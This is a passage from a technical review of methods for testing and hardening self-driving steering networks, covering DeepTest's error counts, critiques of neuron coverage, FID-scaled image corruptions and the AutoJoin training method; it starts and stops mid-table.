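| λ | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,666 | 23,391 | 29,649 |
| 3 | 1,396 | 2,414 | 3,376 |
| 5 | 95 | 330 | 641 |
| 7 | 13 | 89 | 189 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 23 |

The number of errors DeepTest finds depends heavily on how large a steering deviation the tester accepts. At ε = 0.03, raising λ from 1 to 10 cuts the total from 23,391 to 3. The permitted deviation grows only with the square root of λ, so for Chauffeur it rises from 1.5 to 4.7 degrees.

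The paper breaks the total down by transformation only at λ = 5 and ε = 0.03. Setting ε to 0.01 leaves only 95 errors, so at least 49 of the 144 brightness errors must disappear. Setting ε to 0.05 adds another 311 errors, which could belong to any transformation, so brightness might no longer rank first.

DeepTest then checked the flagged pictures by hand for false positives, cases in which the model's command was actually safe. It found 27 among the 330: 14 for Epoch, 8 for Rambo and 5 for Chauffeur. False positives made up 8 per cent of the flagged pictures overall but 16 per cent of Rambo's. The paper describes the check as subjective and approximate, though all the authors reviewed the pictures and agreed on the result.

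Brightness would still have the most errors at these thresholds even if all 27 false positives belonged to it. The smaller counts are less secure, because the paper does not list the false positives by transformation. One example it shows is an Epoch picture shifted 50 pixels right and 50 down, but Epoch's other 13 false positives could, in principle, be its 13 rotation errors. Nobody looked for dangerous commands among the pictures that passed or the settings that the filter had removed.

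### The right angle for a shifted picture

Changing the brightness, contrast or blur of an image leaves the road in the same place, so the driver's original steering angle is still a fair reference as long as the road is visible. Translation, shear and rotation move the road within the image, so the correct angle may change too.

NVIDIA's engineers relied on this when they trained DAVE-2 on shifted views with corrected commands. In an early experiment, Bojarski and colleagues mounted three cameras on the left, centre and right of a car's hood and trained a network to tell which camera had taken a picture. They later used the side cameras' images as training examples, because each one shows the road as the centre camera would see it if the car had drifted sideways.

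The two side cameras provide only two positions, so Bojarski and colleagues warped the picture from the nearest camera to simulate other sideways shifts and every change in the car's direction. An exact result would require the distance to everything in the scene, so they treated all points below the horizon as flat ground and all points above it as infinitely far away. This distorts cars, poles and trees, but in their experience it did not hurt training much. They drew the size of each shift and turn at random from a bell curve twice as wide as the one they measured for human drivers. They corrected each steering command so that it would bring the car back within two seconds.

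Under DeepTest's relation, such a correction counts as an error once it exceeds the limit. This matters more for larger shifts. If the camera covers 60 degrees from left to right, moving a 640-pixel-wide picture sideways by 100 pixels, DeepTest's strongest setting, makes the car appear to point about 10 degrees away from the road. At 8.94 metres per second, the speed of the simulated car in Ghalan and colleagues' study, a car that really pointed that way and kept its wheels straight would move 1.6 metres sideways in a second. With 0.668 metres to spare, it would leave its lane in under half a second. A model that ignored the shift would therefore pass the test even though it would drive off the road. At the mildest setting, 10 pixels, the car appears to turn by only 1 degree and would move sideways at 0.16 metres per second, so the driver's angle is still a reasonable reference.

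A similar calculation works for shear. On flat ground, shearing the image by a factor s makes the road look as if the car had moved sideways by s times the height of its camera. If the camera sits 1.4 metres above the road, DeepTest's mildest shear corresponds to a drift of 14 centimetres and its strongest to a drift of 1.4 metres. The match is imperfect because DeepTest also shears everything above the horizon, which a real drift would not do, but some of Rambo's 23 shear errors could still be sensible corrections for the apparent drift.

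If a knock turns the camera on its mount while the car is following its lane, the picture shifts much as it would if the car had moved, but the driver's original steering angle is still correct. Tian and colleagues describe these transformations as imitating changes in camera perspective or movements of objects. Steering differently in response to a translated picture can be a fault if only the camera moved, but a necessary correction if the car did.

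Training also matters. Udacity's training data included left- and right-camera images, so entrants could have trained their models to correct for shifted views, as NVIDIA did. The DeepTest paper does not report whether the developers of Chauffeur, Epoch and Rambo did this. If only one of them did, its model would react more strongly to translation, and DeepTest would record more errors for it even though it was steering as trained.

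The filter is meant to remove settings at which the driver's angle no longer applies, but it relies on the model's own average error to identify them. That error can be large because the correct angle has changed or because the model fails where the correct angle is unchanged, and the filter does not separate the two cases. For strong brightness changes, where the road stays in place, it may therefore discard the failures that a tester wants to find. Testers could avoid this by deciding in advance which settings leave the correct angle unchanged. Lambertenghi and colleagues did this in their 2025 simulator benchmark when they excluded rotation and shear altogether.

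### Fog, rain and retraining

Tian and colleagues also added fog and rain with Photoshop effects. They did not filter these results, because the weather should not change the steering angle. At λ = 5 they counted 4,448 errors in fog and 741 in rain. (Their text swaps the two totals, but both of their tables agree on this order.) Rambo made 4,112 of the fog errors, and Chauffeur made 650 of the rain errors. Neither total is comparable with the 144 errors for brightness, which were counted after filtering. They then retrained Epoch on its original training data plus two-thirds of the fog and rain pictures, keeping the driver's angles as labels, and tested it on the remaining third. Epoch's error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the unaltered versions. But they had split the pictures from a single drive at random, so many test pictures probably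 had near-identical neighbours in the training set. After retraining, Epoch steered more accurately in artificial rain than in the clear originals, which suggests that it had partly learned this particular drive. The experiment did not include the seven simple transformations, so it does not show whether retraining would reduce the 330 errors.

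## Whether a change in active neurons signals a change in steering

DeepTest's guided search keeps an altered picture if it activates new neurons, whether or not the steering command changes. Tian and colleagues justify this by arguing that every neuron's output affects the final output, so activating more neurons should produce more varied commands. If they are right, a tester could use neuron counts alone to rank transformations by how much they change steering.

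### Coverage and steering angle

Tian and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation between neuron coverage and steering angle. The correlation is 1 if higher coverage always goes with a larger angle, −1 if it always goes with a smaller one, and near 0 if neither tends to happen. They also compared coverage between left and right turns.

| Network | Correlation with steering angle | Left-right difference in coverage |
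|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur, whole model | −0.10 | negligible |
| Chauffeur CNN | 0.28 | negligible |
| Chauffeur LSTM | −0.10 | negligible |
| Rambo, whole model | −0.11 | negligible |
| Rambo S1 | −0.19 | large |
| Rambo S2 | 0.10 | not significant |
| Rambo S3 | −0.11 | not significant |
| Epoch | 0.78 | small |

Only Epoch shows a strong relationship. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, is 61 per cent for Epoch and about 1 per cent for Chauffeur and Rambo as whole models.

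All eight correlations nevertheless have a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong arising by chance if the two quantities were unrelated. A small p-value is evidence that the correlation is not exactly zero, but for a given correlation it shrinks as the number of pictures grows. A correlation of 0.10 has a p-value of about 0.3 with 100 pictures, 0.0015 with 1,000 and 10⁻²³ with 10,000, but it accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in each case. The p-values also assume that the pictures are independent. Successive frames of a driving video are nearly identical, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

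Even Epoch's correlation of 0.78 does not show that a change in coverage signals a change in steering. It was calculated across different road scenes, whereas activation sensitivity concerns two versions of the same scene. The steering angle is also signed (left is positive in the results table), so a network that activated more neurons in sharp bends in either direction would have a correlation close to zero. The 70,000 altered pictures could have provided a direct test, but the paper does not report whether those with the largest change in coverage also had the largest change in steering.

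The direction of the relationship is uncertain too. Epoch's coverage was lower on left turns than on right turns, the opposite of what a correlation of 0.78 would normally imply. Chauffeur's results conflict in the same way, so the left and right labels may be swapped for these two models. The paper's definition of the steering angle doesn't resolve this, because it describes both positive and negative values as left turns.

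### Coverage and counted errors

Another check is to set Epoch's coverage increases beside its error counts.

| Transformation | Median increase in Epoch's coverage | Counted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Shear | 398% | 0 |
| Brightness | 269% | 32 |
| Rotation | 193% | 13 |
| Contrast | 179% | 12 |
| Translation | 155% | 35 |
| Scaling | 93% | 10 |
| Blur | 21% | 27 |

Shear raised coverage most and caused no counted errors, while blur raised it least and caused 27. The rank correlation between coverage increase and error count is −0.25, but it becomes +0.20 without shear, so the negative correlation depends on that one transformation.

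The zero is the least reliable figure in the table. Epoch may have steered well on the sheared pictures, or so badly that DeepTest's error filter discarded all ten settings. The second possibility is quite plausible, since even the mildest shear moves the bottom row of the camera frame 48 pixels to the left. In that case, the transformation with the largest effect on the neurons would also have had a severe effect on the steering, as Tian and colleagues would expect. The 27 blur errors may stem from a few difficult seed images rather than from the blur. The comparison therefore neither supports nor refutes the use of coverage as a stand-in for steering changes.

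Tian and colleagues did not filter the errors from the guided search. They counted 89 for Chauffeur, 65 for Epoch and 666 for Rambo. If these come from the 254, 221 and 864 pictures that the search kept, the error rates are 35, 29 and 77 per cent. But the distortions accumulate during the search, and at some point the driver's angle may no longer be correct. The paper also doesn't report a second search that stacks the same number of transformations at random, which would be needed to credit coverage with finding these errors.

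### Later tests of neuron coverage

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran a much larger test on six image classifiers and two versions of DAVE-2 that predict steering from Udacity pictures. They altered sets of 100 pictures with two attack algorithms, which use a network's weights to calculate small pixel changes that make its output wrong. To each attack they added a term that rewards evenly spread activity within a layer, which tends to raise coverage, and they varied the term's weighting from 0 to 100,000. This produced 2,095 sets of altered pictures.

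They then correlated each set's coverage with the attack's success rate. For the steering models, they divided the range of angles into 25 intervals of 2 degrees and treated each interval as a class. Of the 64 combinations of eight networks, two attacks and four activation thresholds, only two showed a strong positive correlation (0.7 or more), both in the same digit-recognition network, and 33 showed a negative correlation. For the standard DAVE-2 at DeepTest's stated threshold of 0.2, the correlations were −0.17 and −0.16.

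Part of the negative relationship comes from the experiment's design. As the weight on even activity rose from 0 to 100,000, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65 to 35 per cent, presumably because an attack that must also spread activity across a layer is less free to push the output in the wrong direction. The attacks are also tailored to each picture and network, unlike blur and brightness changes. The result is good evidence against maximising coverage as a way to find errors, but only indirect evidence on how ordinary image changes affect steering.

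Harel-Canada and colleagues also found no strong positive correlation between coverage and errors in pictures generated with DeepTest's public code. Many of these pictures had become completely white, which strong brightness and contrast settings can cause, but were still labelled with the driver's original steering angle. A white picture shows no road, but it may well activate new neurons.

Earlier studies linked high coverage to finding errors. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, attribute this link to how those studies generated their test pictures. Finer coverage criteria divide a network's possible activity into many small regions. In a preliminary exploration, the team found adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool the network) throughout these regions, but very few natural pictures. A search designed to fool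 the network can therefore raise coverage and find errors at the same time, even if coverage did not guide it to the errors.

Many errors can also remain when coverage is high. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, still found unusual behaviour after their tests had activated every neuron. In DeepTest, ordinary road pictures alone activated almost all the neurons in Rambo's S3, yet Rambo still made thousands of errors in artificial fog.

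### Coverage as a measure of diversity

Defenders of neuron coverage can reply that it was meant to measure how comprehensive a set of tests is, not to count errors. Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced it for that purpose in *DeepXplore* (2017). All 10,000 test pictures in a standard collection of handwritten digits activated only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in their three digit-recognition networks, so there was plenty left to test. On this view, a weak correlation with errors is no objection, because a varied set of tests can include many pictures that the network handles correctly.

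Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, agree that coverage differs from finding errors. A test set of only difficult edge cases may reveal many faults while covering little of a network's normal activity. But they reject treating coverage as diversity, because diversity has no single definition. Two pictures that look almost identical to a person can produce very different activity in a network.

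The experiments of Harel-Canada and colleagues also pose a problem for the diversity defence. They took equal numbers of each handwritten digit and altered the pictures until coverage had risen by about 40 per cent. The network then classified 45 per cent of the altered pictures as an 8, the digit that already tends to activate the most neurons, so its outputs had become less varied. The same could happen in a steering network if its coverage rises towards one side of the steering range, as it does in Epoch.

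### What a count of active neurons misses

In DAVE-2, the last hidden layer has ten units, and the steering output is a weighted sum of their values plus a constant. When a transformation changes those values, the output changes by

Δf = w₁Δa₁ + w₂Δa₂ + … + w₁₀Δa₁₀

where Δa is the change in a unit's value and w is its weight. Suppose two units have weights of 0.5 and −0.5. If both rise from 0 to 1, two more neurons are active but the steering stays the same, because the changes cancel out. If the first unit was already active and rises from 1 to 3, the count does not change but the steering output moves by 1. The count ignores both the size of each change and whether it pushes the steering left or right.

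Neuron coverage also counts every neuron equally, whatever its layer. Harel-Canada and colleagues report 82,669 neurons for DAVE-2, which is the total for a 100×100 pixel input if every position in every filter's map counts as a neuron. The first convolutional layer then holds 67 per cent of the neurons, and the ten units that directly determine the steering make up about 0.01 per cent. Tian and colleagues instead average each map to one number. In the same network, this would leave 236 convolutional neurons and 1,325 fully connected ones, so coverage would mostly describe the later layers. The two methods could therefore produce quite different coverage figures for the same blurred image.

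### Measuring the size and pattern of the change

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, propose a measure without a threshold, called neural coverage or NLC. They point out that a neuron below the threshold can still influence the output, and that neurons in a layer work together. For a set of pictures, NLC takes the variance of each neuron's output, which measures how widely it spreads, and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far they rise and fall together. For a layer of m neurons, it adds up the absolute values and divides by m²:

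NLC of a layer = Σ |cov(aᵢ, aⱼ)| / m²

A network's NLC is the sum of the values for its layers. Yuan and colleagues report that NLC correlates with how diverse a test set is and how well the set reveals errors. In one test, NLC was the only measure to rank 10,000 ordinary pictures above 1,000 subtly altered ones that had not changed the network's predictions.

Kim and colleagues dispute this ranking. They compared two such sets on 101 deliberately damaged networks, and the altered pictures exposed 46 while the ordinary pictures exposed 44. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89 per cent of NLC's total, so the measure largely loses the differences between layers that it was designed to capture. They recommend reporting each layer separately.

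For comparing a seed image with its altered copy, NLC has a further limitation. If blur lowered a neuron's output by the same amount in every picture, the variance and covariances would stay the same, and so would NLC. Surprise adequacy, an earlier family of measures that Yuan and colleagues also describe, can detect such a shift because it compares a new picture's activity with the activity recorded on the training data. One version uses the Mahalanobis distance:

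D² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

Here a is the list of neuron outputs for the new picture, μ is their average on the training data and Σ is the matrix of their variances and covariances. If two neurons vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 5, a shift of 5 from the average gives a distance of 5 for the first neuron and 1 for the second. The distance also gives more weight to a change that breaks the usual relationship between two neurons. It measures how unusual the activity is but not whether the change affects the steering, so a tester would still need to combine it with the network's weights or check the steering command.

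In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tried to predict failures from the geometry of a network's activity on ordinary pictures. They trained image classifiers of five architectures and recorded the activity in the layer before the output, where the pictures of each class form a cloud of points. Networks whose clouds had a lower effective dimension (roughly, they spread out in fewer directions) did worse when reused for classes they had not been trained on, even if their accuracy on the original classes was almost the same. These failures come from new kinds of object, not from blurred, bright or low-contrast pictures. A steering network also has no classes, so testers would first have to group its pictures another way, such as by steering angle, and then check whether the shape of those groups predicts errors on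 degraded images.

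## Steering accuracy as blur, noise, colour change and distortion increase

DeepTest reports one error total per transformation and leaves out the settings at which a model did badly on average, so it cannot show how steering worsens as a change grows stronger. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering* by training NVIDIA's DAVE-2 network on unaltered road pictures and testing it on pictures with one kind of change at a time, at five strengths. They also put the changes on a common scale of severity and used the results to train networks that cope better with degraded pictures.

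### Nine factors and one accuracy score

The nine factors are blur, noise, radial distortion and six colour channels. Noise adds a random number to every pixel. Radial distortion bends the picture as a poor lens does, with the largest shifts far from the centre. Three of the channels are the amounts of red, green and blue in a pixel. The other three describe the same pixel by hue (its place on the colour wheel), saturation (how far it is from grey) and value (the largest of the red, green and blue amounts, a rough measure of brightness). Rotation, translation, scaling and shear are not among the nine.

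For a channel with values v between a and b, the rules are:

darker: v′ = αa + (1 − α)v

lighter: v′ = αb + (1 − α)v

The severity α runs from 0 to 1. In most channels a is 0 and b is 255, but hue ends at 179, and value starts at 10 so that no picture turns completely black. Lightening the row of pixels 100, 100, 180, 180 with α = 0.2 gives 131, 131, 195, 195. This brightens the row but shrinks the step at the edge from 80 to 64, so each rule changes brightness and contrast together. Unlike DeepTest's brightness setting, neither rule pushes a pixel past the maximum.

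Shen and colleagues score a network by its mean accuracy. They calculate the share of pictures with a steering error below each of six limits (1.5, 3, 7.5, 15, 30 and 75 degrees), then average the six shares. A picture with an error of 2 degrees passes five of the six limits and contributes 83 per cent, while one with an error of 20 degrees passes two and contributes 33 per cent. The score is sensitive to small errors but barely reflects differences between large ones, since errors of 31 and 74 degrees count the same.

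A limit of 75 degrees only makes sense for the steering wheel, because a car's front wheels cannot turn that far. At the typical steering ratio of 15 to 1, an error of 15 degrees at the steering wheel puts the front wheels off by one degree, enough to take Ghalan and colleagues' simulated car out of its lane within two seconds. A network that was off by 14 degrees on every picture would still have a mean accuracy of 50 per cent.

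### FID as a scale of severity

A blur of 10 pixels and an α of 0.5 have no common unit, so Shen and colleagues measured both by the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It compares two sets of pictures, here the unaltered set and its altered copy. Inception-v3, a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers, its features. FID then compares the averages μ and the covariance matrices Σ of the two sets:

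FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For example, two sets with averages of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 have an FID of 9 + 1 = 10. The steering network's sensitivity to a factor is the slope of its accuracy curve, which is the change in mean accuracy per unit of FID.

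Shen and colleagues used the same measurements to choose which strengths to test. They started with ten settings per factor (ten in each direction for the colour channels), kept the weakest and the strongest, and picked three in between. They defined the gap between two neighbouring settings as the change in accuracy plus the change in FID, with FID divided by its largest value. For example, if accuracy falls by 10 percentage points and FID rises by a tenth of its largest value, the gap is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. They chose the three settings that made the smallest gap as large as possible, which puts more of them where accuracy falls steeply.

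FID avoids the dependence on arbitrary parameter ranges that affects DeepTest's averages, because widening the range of a blur setting makes its curve longer but not steeper. FID also reflects the content of pictures, which a pixel-by-pixel difference does not. Shen and colleagues prefer FID to pixel distance because it separates the factors' curves more widely. That is a weak reason to treat it as a neutral measure, since a scale that captured everything relevant to steering would bring the curves together.

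FID also depends on which image changes Inception-v3's features respond to. Object-recognition networks often train on pictures with randomly changed colours, so that they recognise a car whatever its colour. If Inception-v3's features react little to colour, a large colour change gets a low FID, which makes the steering network look very sensitive to colour. FID also doesn't match each altered picture to its original, so mirroring every picture in a varied set would leave the FID close to zero, although every steering command should change sign. For a similar reason, FID would be a poor scale for translation or rotation.

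### Which factors cost the most accuracy

The table shows the mean accuracy, in per cent, of the network trained only on unaltered pictures. The last column gives the accuracy at level 5 after the special training described below. The averages match the paper's results for SullyChen, a public driving dataset from which Shen and colleagues took about 10,000 pictures.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 5 after training |
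|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 88.2 | 88.1 | 86.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 | 88.6 |
| Noise | 88.3 | 86.0 | 81.4 | 76.4 | 73.2 | 79.4 |
| Distortion | 88.6 | 75.0 | 57.7 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 83.3 |
| Red, darker | 87.8 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 88.6 |
| Red, lighter | 87.7 | 61.4 | 52.1 | 47.4 | 45.1 | 89.4 |
| Green, darker | 88.5 | 73.0 | 53.5 | 48.2 | 44.2 | 90.0 |
| Green, lighter | 87.9 | 69.6 | 51.2 | 43.7 | 40.0 | 89.9 |
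| Blue, darker | 88.2 | 69.7 | 54.3 | 46.8 | 43.0 | 89.1 |
| Blue, lighter | 87.7 | 66.2 | 52.5 | 47.1 | 42.6 | 89.3 |
| Hue, towards 0 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 63.1 | 52.1 | 51.3 | 89.7 |
| Hue, towards 179 | 88.2 | 69.3 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 51.2 | 89.7 |
| Saturation, lower | 88.1 | 83.9 | 72.6 | 63.8 | 58.4 | 88.9 |
| Saturation, higher | 88.3 | 74.5 | 61.6 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 86.9 |
| Value, darker | 88.5 | 69.4 | 54.6 | 53.2 | 52.6 | 87.8 |
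| Value, lighter | 88.4 | 70.4 | 49.1 | 43.2 | 39.4 | 76.4 |

For blur, the levels are standard deviations of 1.4, 2.9, 5.9, 10.4 and 16.4 pixels. For noise, they are 20, 50, 100, 150 and 200 brightness units. The colour channels all use α values of 0.02, 0.2, 0.5, 0.65 and 1. The same level number can correspond to different FID values for different factors, so only the curves of accuracy against FID compare factors on a common scale.

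On those curves, Shen and colleagues found the network most sensitive to value and least sensitive to blur and noise. It was also more sensitive to the colour channels as a group than to blur, noise and distortion. Fading a picture a fifth of the way to white lowers the raw score by about 18 points, while a blur with a filter 37 pixels wide (level 3) lowers it by about 2.

The finer ranking is less certain. At level 5, lightening the value channel leaves accuracy at 39.4 per cent, and lightening green leaves it at 40.0. Darkening green or blue reduces accuracy more than darkening value does. Shen and colleagues report no error bars, because repeating every training run would have taken too much computing. They also give two sets of average gains for the same method, network and data, which differ by up to one point.

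Distortion lowers scores almost as much as changes to the colour channels do, so it does not fit with blur and noise either. Its strong settings are extreme. In the standard lens formula, a point at distance r from the centre moves to r(1 + k₁r² + k₂r⁴), where r is measured in focal lengths, here 1,000 pixels. A point 200 pixels from the centre moves by 8 pixels at level 1, 83 at level 2 and 416 at level 3. Scores fall steeply between levels 1 and 2, where the displacement grows about tenfold.

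Some colour changes reduce accuracy sharply while removing little information from the picture. Lowering saturation to zero gives a grey picture that a person could still use to drive, but accuracy drops to 58.4 per cent. Setting the green channel to 255 leaves the road fully visible in red and blue, yet lowers accuracy by almost 50 points. Hue provides a check on the measurements because its scale is circular. The values 0 and 179 are nearly the same red, so at α = 1 both directions produce almost identical pictures, with accuracies of 51.3 and 51.2 per cent.

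Accuracy is still 52.6 per cent on the almost black images (value, darker, level 5). A network that steered nearly straight ahead whatever the image would do fairly well on straight roads, so a score around 50 probably means the steering has largely stopped following the road. Scores near 40 suggest commands that are actively wrong.

The small effect of blur was found with Gaussian blur, which softens edges equally in all directions. Shen and colleagues also tested seven effects from ImageNet-C, a standard collection of image corruptions. Motion blur, which smears the image along a line, lowered accuracy to 76.4 per cent at its mildest setting and 60.3 per cent at its strongest. Making the pixels coarser had no effect. Accuracy averaged between 52 and 56 per cent for each of fog, frost and snow, close to the scores for strong lightening.

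The mildest blur here uses a filter as large as DeepTest's largest Gaussian filter, and it barely reduced the accuracy of Shen and colleagues' network. Although the networks and images differ, this supports the suspicion that blur contributed little to Epoch's 27 blur errors.

### Training on the most harmful settings

Adversarial training teaches a network with the inputs on which it does worst. The usual way to find them is to calculate gradients, which give the direction in which to adjust each input to increase the error. For changes such as lens distortion these are difficult to derive. Shen and colleagues avoid the problem by testing a short list of settings:

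1. Make altered copies of the training pictures at every level of every factor.
2. Test the current network on validation pictures (pictures held back for checking progress) at each level, and select the level with the lowest accuracy for each of the nine factors.
3. Add the nine selected sets to the unaltered pictures, train the network on all of them for a while, and return to step 2.
4. After the last round, train on unaltered pictures alone, and stop if accuracy on the validation pictures as a whole begins to fall.

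If the validation scores resembled those in the table, the first round would select level 5 for every factor except distortion, where level 4 scores slightly lower. It would select the lighter or higher direction for all six colour channels. Once the network has learned those settings, other levels become the worst and enter the next round.

An optional fourth input channel gives the network the strength of each spatial frequency in the picture. Blur removes high frequencies (fine detail) and noise adds them, so this channel makes both changes easy to detect. Adding the channel lengthens training by at least half.

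On SullyChen, the full method raised mean accuracy by 2.1 points on unaltered pictures and by 23.9 points on pictures with one of the nine changes. The gain was 22.1 points on six sets that combined all nine changes, and 13.8 points on the ImageNet-C effects, which were not in the training set. Among these effects, accuracy rose by 30 points for frost and 26 for snow, but only 13 for fog, where accuracy at the strongest setting stayed at 56.1 per cent.

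Most of the improvement on single changes comes from training on altered pictures, as DeepTest had done with fog and rain, rather than from selecting the worst levels. When Shen and colleagues trained a network on every level of every factor at once, it gained 20.0 points. Selecting the worst levels, without the frequency channel, gained 20.7. Selection made more difference on combined changes, where it raised the gain from 12.0 to 17.7 points.

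*Improving Robustness of Learning-based Autonomous Steering Using Adversarial Images* (2021), the first version of the study, describes a network that had neither the frequency channel nor the final training on unaltered pictures. That network did not improve on motion blur, and it scored only 50.6 per cent on the strongest distortion even though it was trained on distorted images. With both additions, accuracy rose to 83.3 per cent on the strongest distortion and from 58.1 to 78.5 per cent on the strongest motion blur, but fell from 82.7 to 79.4 per cent on the strongest noise.

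The gains vary widely between datasets and networks. The table gives the average change in mean accuracy, in percentage points. ResNet-152 is a 152-layer CNN designed to recognise objects.

| Pictures and network | Unaltered | One change | Combined | ImageNet-C effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SullyChen, DAVE-2 | +2.1 | +23.9 | +22.1 | +13.8 |
| Audi, DAVE-2 | +6.0 | +48.5 | +62.4 | +32.7 |
| Honda (11,000 pictures), DAVE-2 | +2.5 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +6.7 |
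| Honda (110,000 pictures), DAVE-2 | −2.6 | +19.9 | +48.6 | +18.3 |
| Waymo, DAVE-2 | +20.3 | +26.8 | +18.2 | +31.1 |
| Honda (11,000 pictures), comma.ai | +0.4 | +15.7 | +0.7 | +12.2 |
| Honda (11,000 pictures), ResNet-152 | −1.0 | +5.2 | +8.0 | +5.3 |

ResNet-152 gains least because, according to Shen and colleagues, it already did well without the special training. The gain of 20 points on unaltered Waymo pictures is odd, and it suggests that the ordinary network had learned that dataset badly. (Waymo's data contain no steering angles, so the networks predicted how fast the car was turning instead.)

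### Altered pictures of familiar places

Some of the scores after training are suspiciously high. The strongest blur averages over a patch 107 pixels wide, yet the trained network scores 88.6 per cent on these pictures, as well as the ordinary network does on barely altered ones. In the darkest pictures, white paint and grey asphalt have almost the same colour, yet the trained network still scores 87.8 per cent.

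The random split of the pictures into training and test sets may explain this, as it may explain Epoch's gains from retraining in DeepTest. Shen and colleagues took five frames per second from a continuous drive and assigned 20 of every 23 to training. For about 98 per cent of test pictures, the network has trained on a picture taken 0.2 seconds earlier or later, along with its blurred and darkened copies. It may identify the place from a patch of colour and output the steering angle it learned there. The Audi and Honda pictures have the same weakness, but Waymo supplies a separate test set.

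This affects the size of the gains more than the ranking of the factors, because the ordinary network had not trained on any altered images. To measure how much of the improvement comes from memorization, a tester would have to keep entire roads out of the training data.

### AutoJoin

In *AutoJoin*, Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2022) kept the nine factors but chose strengths at random instead of searching for the worst levels. They counted lightening and darkening as separate changes, using the same two formulas, so the six channels gave twelve alterations, and blur, noise and distortion brought the total to 15. Each training image received one of the 15, taken in turn, at a random strength between zero and a current maximum. The maximum started at zero and rose by a tenth of the full range after each pass through the data that reduced the network's error.

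The network also has a second task during training. Its early layers feed both the layers that predict the steering angle and a decoder, a small network that tries to reconstruct the unaltered picture. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors:

L = λ₁ × (reconstruction error) + λ₂ × (steering error)

The steering error has ten times the weight of the reconstruction error for three of the four datasets, and the weights are reversed for Waymo. Reconstructing the clean picture should train the early layers to keep the information that blur or darkening has not destroyed. After training, the steering network runs without the decoder.

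The next table gives mean accuracy in per cent. "Plain mixing" is an ordinary network trained on all 15 alterations at random strengths. Villarreal and colleagues added this comparison in a later version of the paper. A2D2 is the Audi dataset, and ResNet-50 is a version of ResNet-152 with fewer layers.

| Dataset and network | Test pictures | Unaltered training | Plain mixing | Shen's method | AutoJoin |
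|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SullyChen, DAVE-2 | unaltered | 86.2 | 78.2 | 87.4 | 89.5 |
| SullyChen, DAVE-2 | one alteration | 66.2 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 86.9 |
| A2D2, DAVE-2 | unaltered | 78.0 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 84.7 |
| A2D2, DAVE-2 | one alteration | 61.5 | 77.3 | 78.8 | 83.7 |
| Honda, ResNet-50 | unaltered | 92.9 | 88.6 | 97.1 | 96.5 |
| Honda, ResNet-50 | one alteration | 73.1 | 86.1 | 93.1 | 94.6 |
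| Waymo, ResNet-50 | unaltered | 61.8 | 61.8 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Waymo, ResNet-50 | one alteration | 56.0 | 61.5 | 64.1 | 63.8 |

AutoJoin is more accurate than Shen's method on altered pictures in three of the four datasets, by 1.5 to 4.9 points, and slightly less accurate on Waymo. It is also faster, taking 131 seconds for one pass through the Honda data, compared with 785 for Shen's method. Plain mixing achieves between 42 and 71 per cent of AutoJoin's gain on altered pictures, but on SullyChen it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by 8 points.

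AutoJoin's decoder contributes less than the design suggests. Removing it lowers the score on altered SullyChen pictures by only 1.2 points, to 85.8 per cent, still far above the 74.9 per cent for plain mixing. AutoJoin without the decoder and the plain mixing network both train on the same 15 alterations at random strengths. The gap between them is most likely due to AutoJoin's gradual increase in strength, although the description of plain mixing is unclear about whether it also used that schedule.

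Choosing the five levels by FID also makes little difference to training. When Villarreal and colleagues used Shen's fixed levels in AutoJoin instead of random ones, accuracy on altered images fell by 2.1 points on SullyChen, 1.0 on A2D2 and 0.1 on Waymo, and rose by 0.3 on Honda.

The A2D2 figures cast doubt on Shen and colleagues' most impressive number, a gain of up to 97 per cent on the Audi data. Mean accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the ordinary network must have scored below 3 per cent on those pictures and the trained network above 97. A score below 3 per cent means that nearly all of the ordinary network's predictions were more than 75 degrees off. Villarreal and colleagues applied the same training method to Audi pictures with the same type of network and got 80.5 per cent on unaltered ones. On combined changes they found a gain of 24 points, compared with Shen and colleagues'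 62. The two teams probably used different pictures or a different scale for the angle.

### Other datasets and networks

Neither study shows whether value is the most harmful factor and blur the least for every dataset and network. Shen and colleagues report scores by factor for only one combination of dataset and network, and Villarreal and colleagues average theirs over all 75 tests (15 alterations at five levels). Those averages show that total sensitivity varies. For networks trained only on unaltered pictures, accuracy fell by an average of 20 points on SullyChen, 16 on A2D2, 20 on Honda and 6 on Waymo. But the SullyChen and A2D2 results come from DAVE-2 and the others from ResNet-50, so the effect of the network can't be separated from that of the data. Accuracy on Waymo was also low from the start, so it had less room to fall.

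Villarreal and colleagues provide indirect evidence from an experiment that left out one group of alterations during training. The table shows how many points accuracy fell on the ImageNet-C effects as a result.

| Group left out | SullyChen | A2D2 | Honda | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
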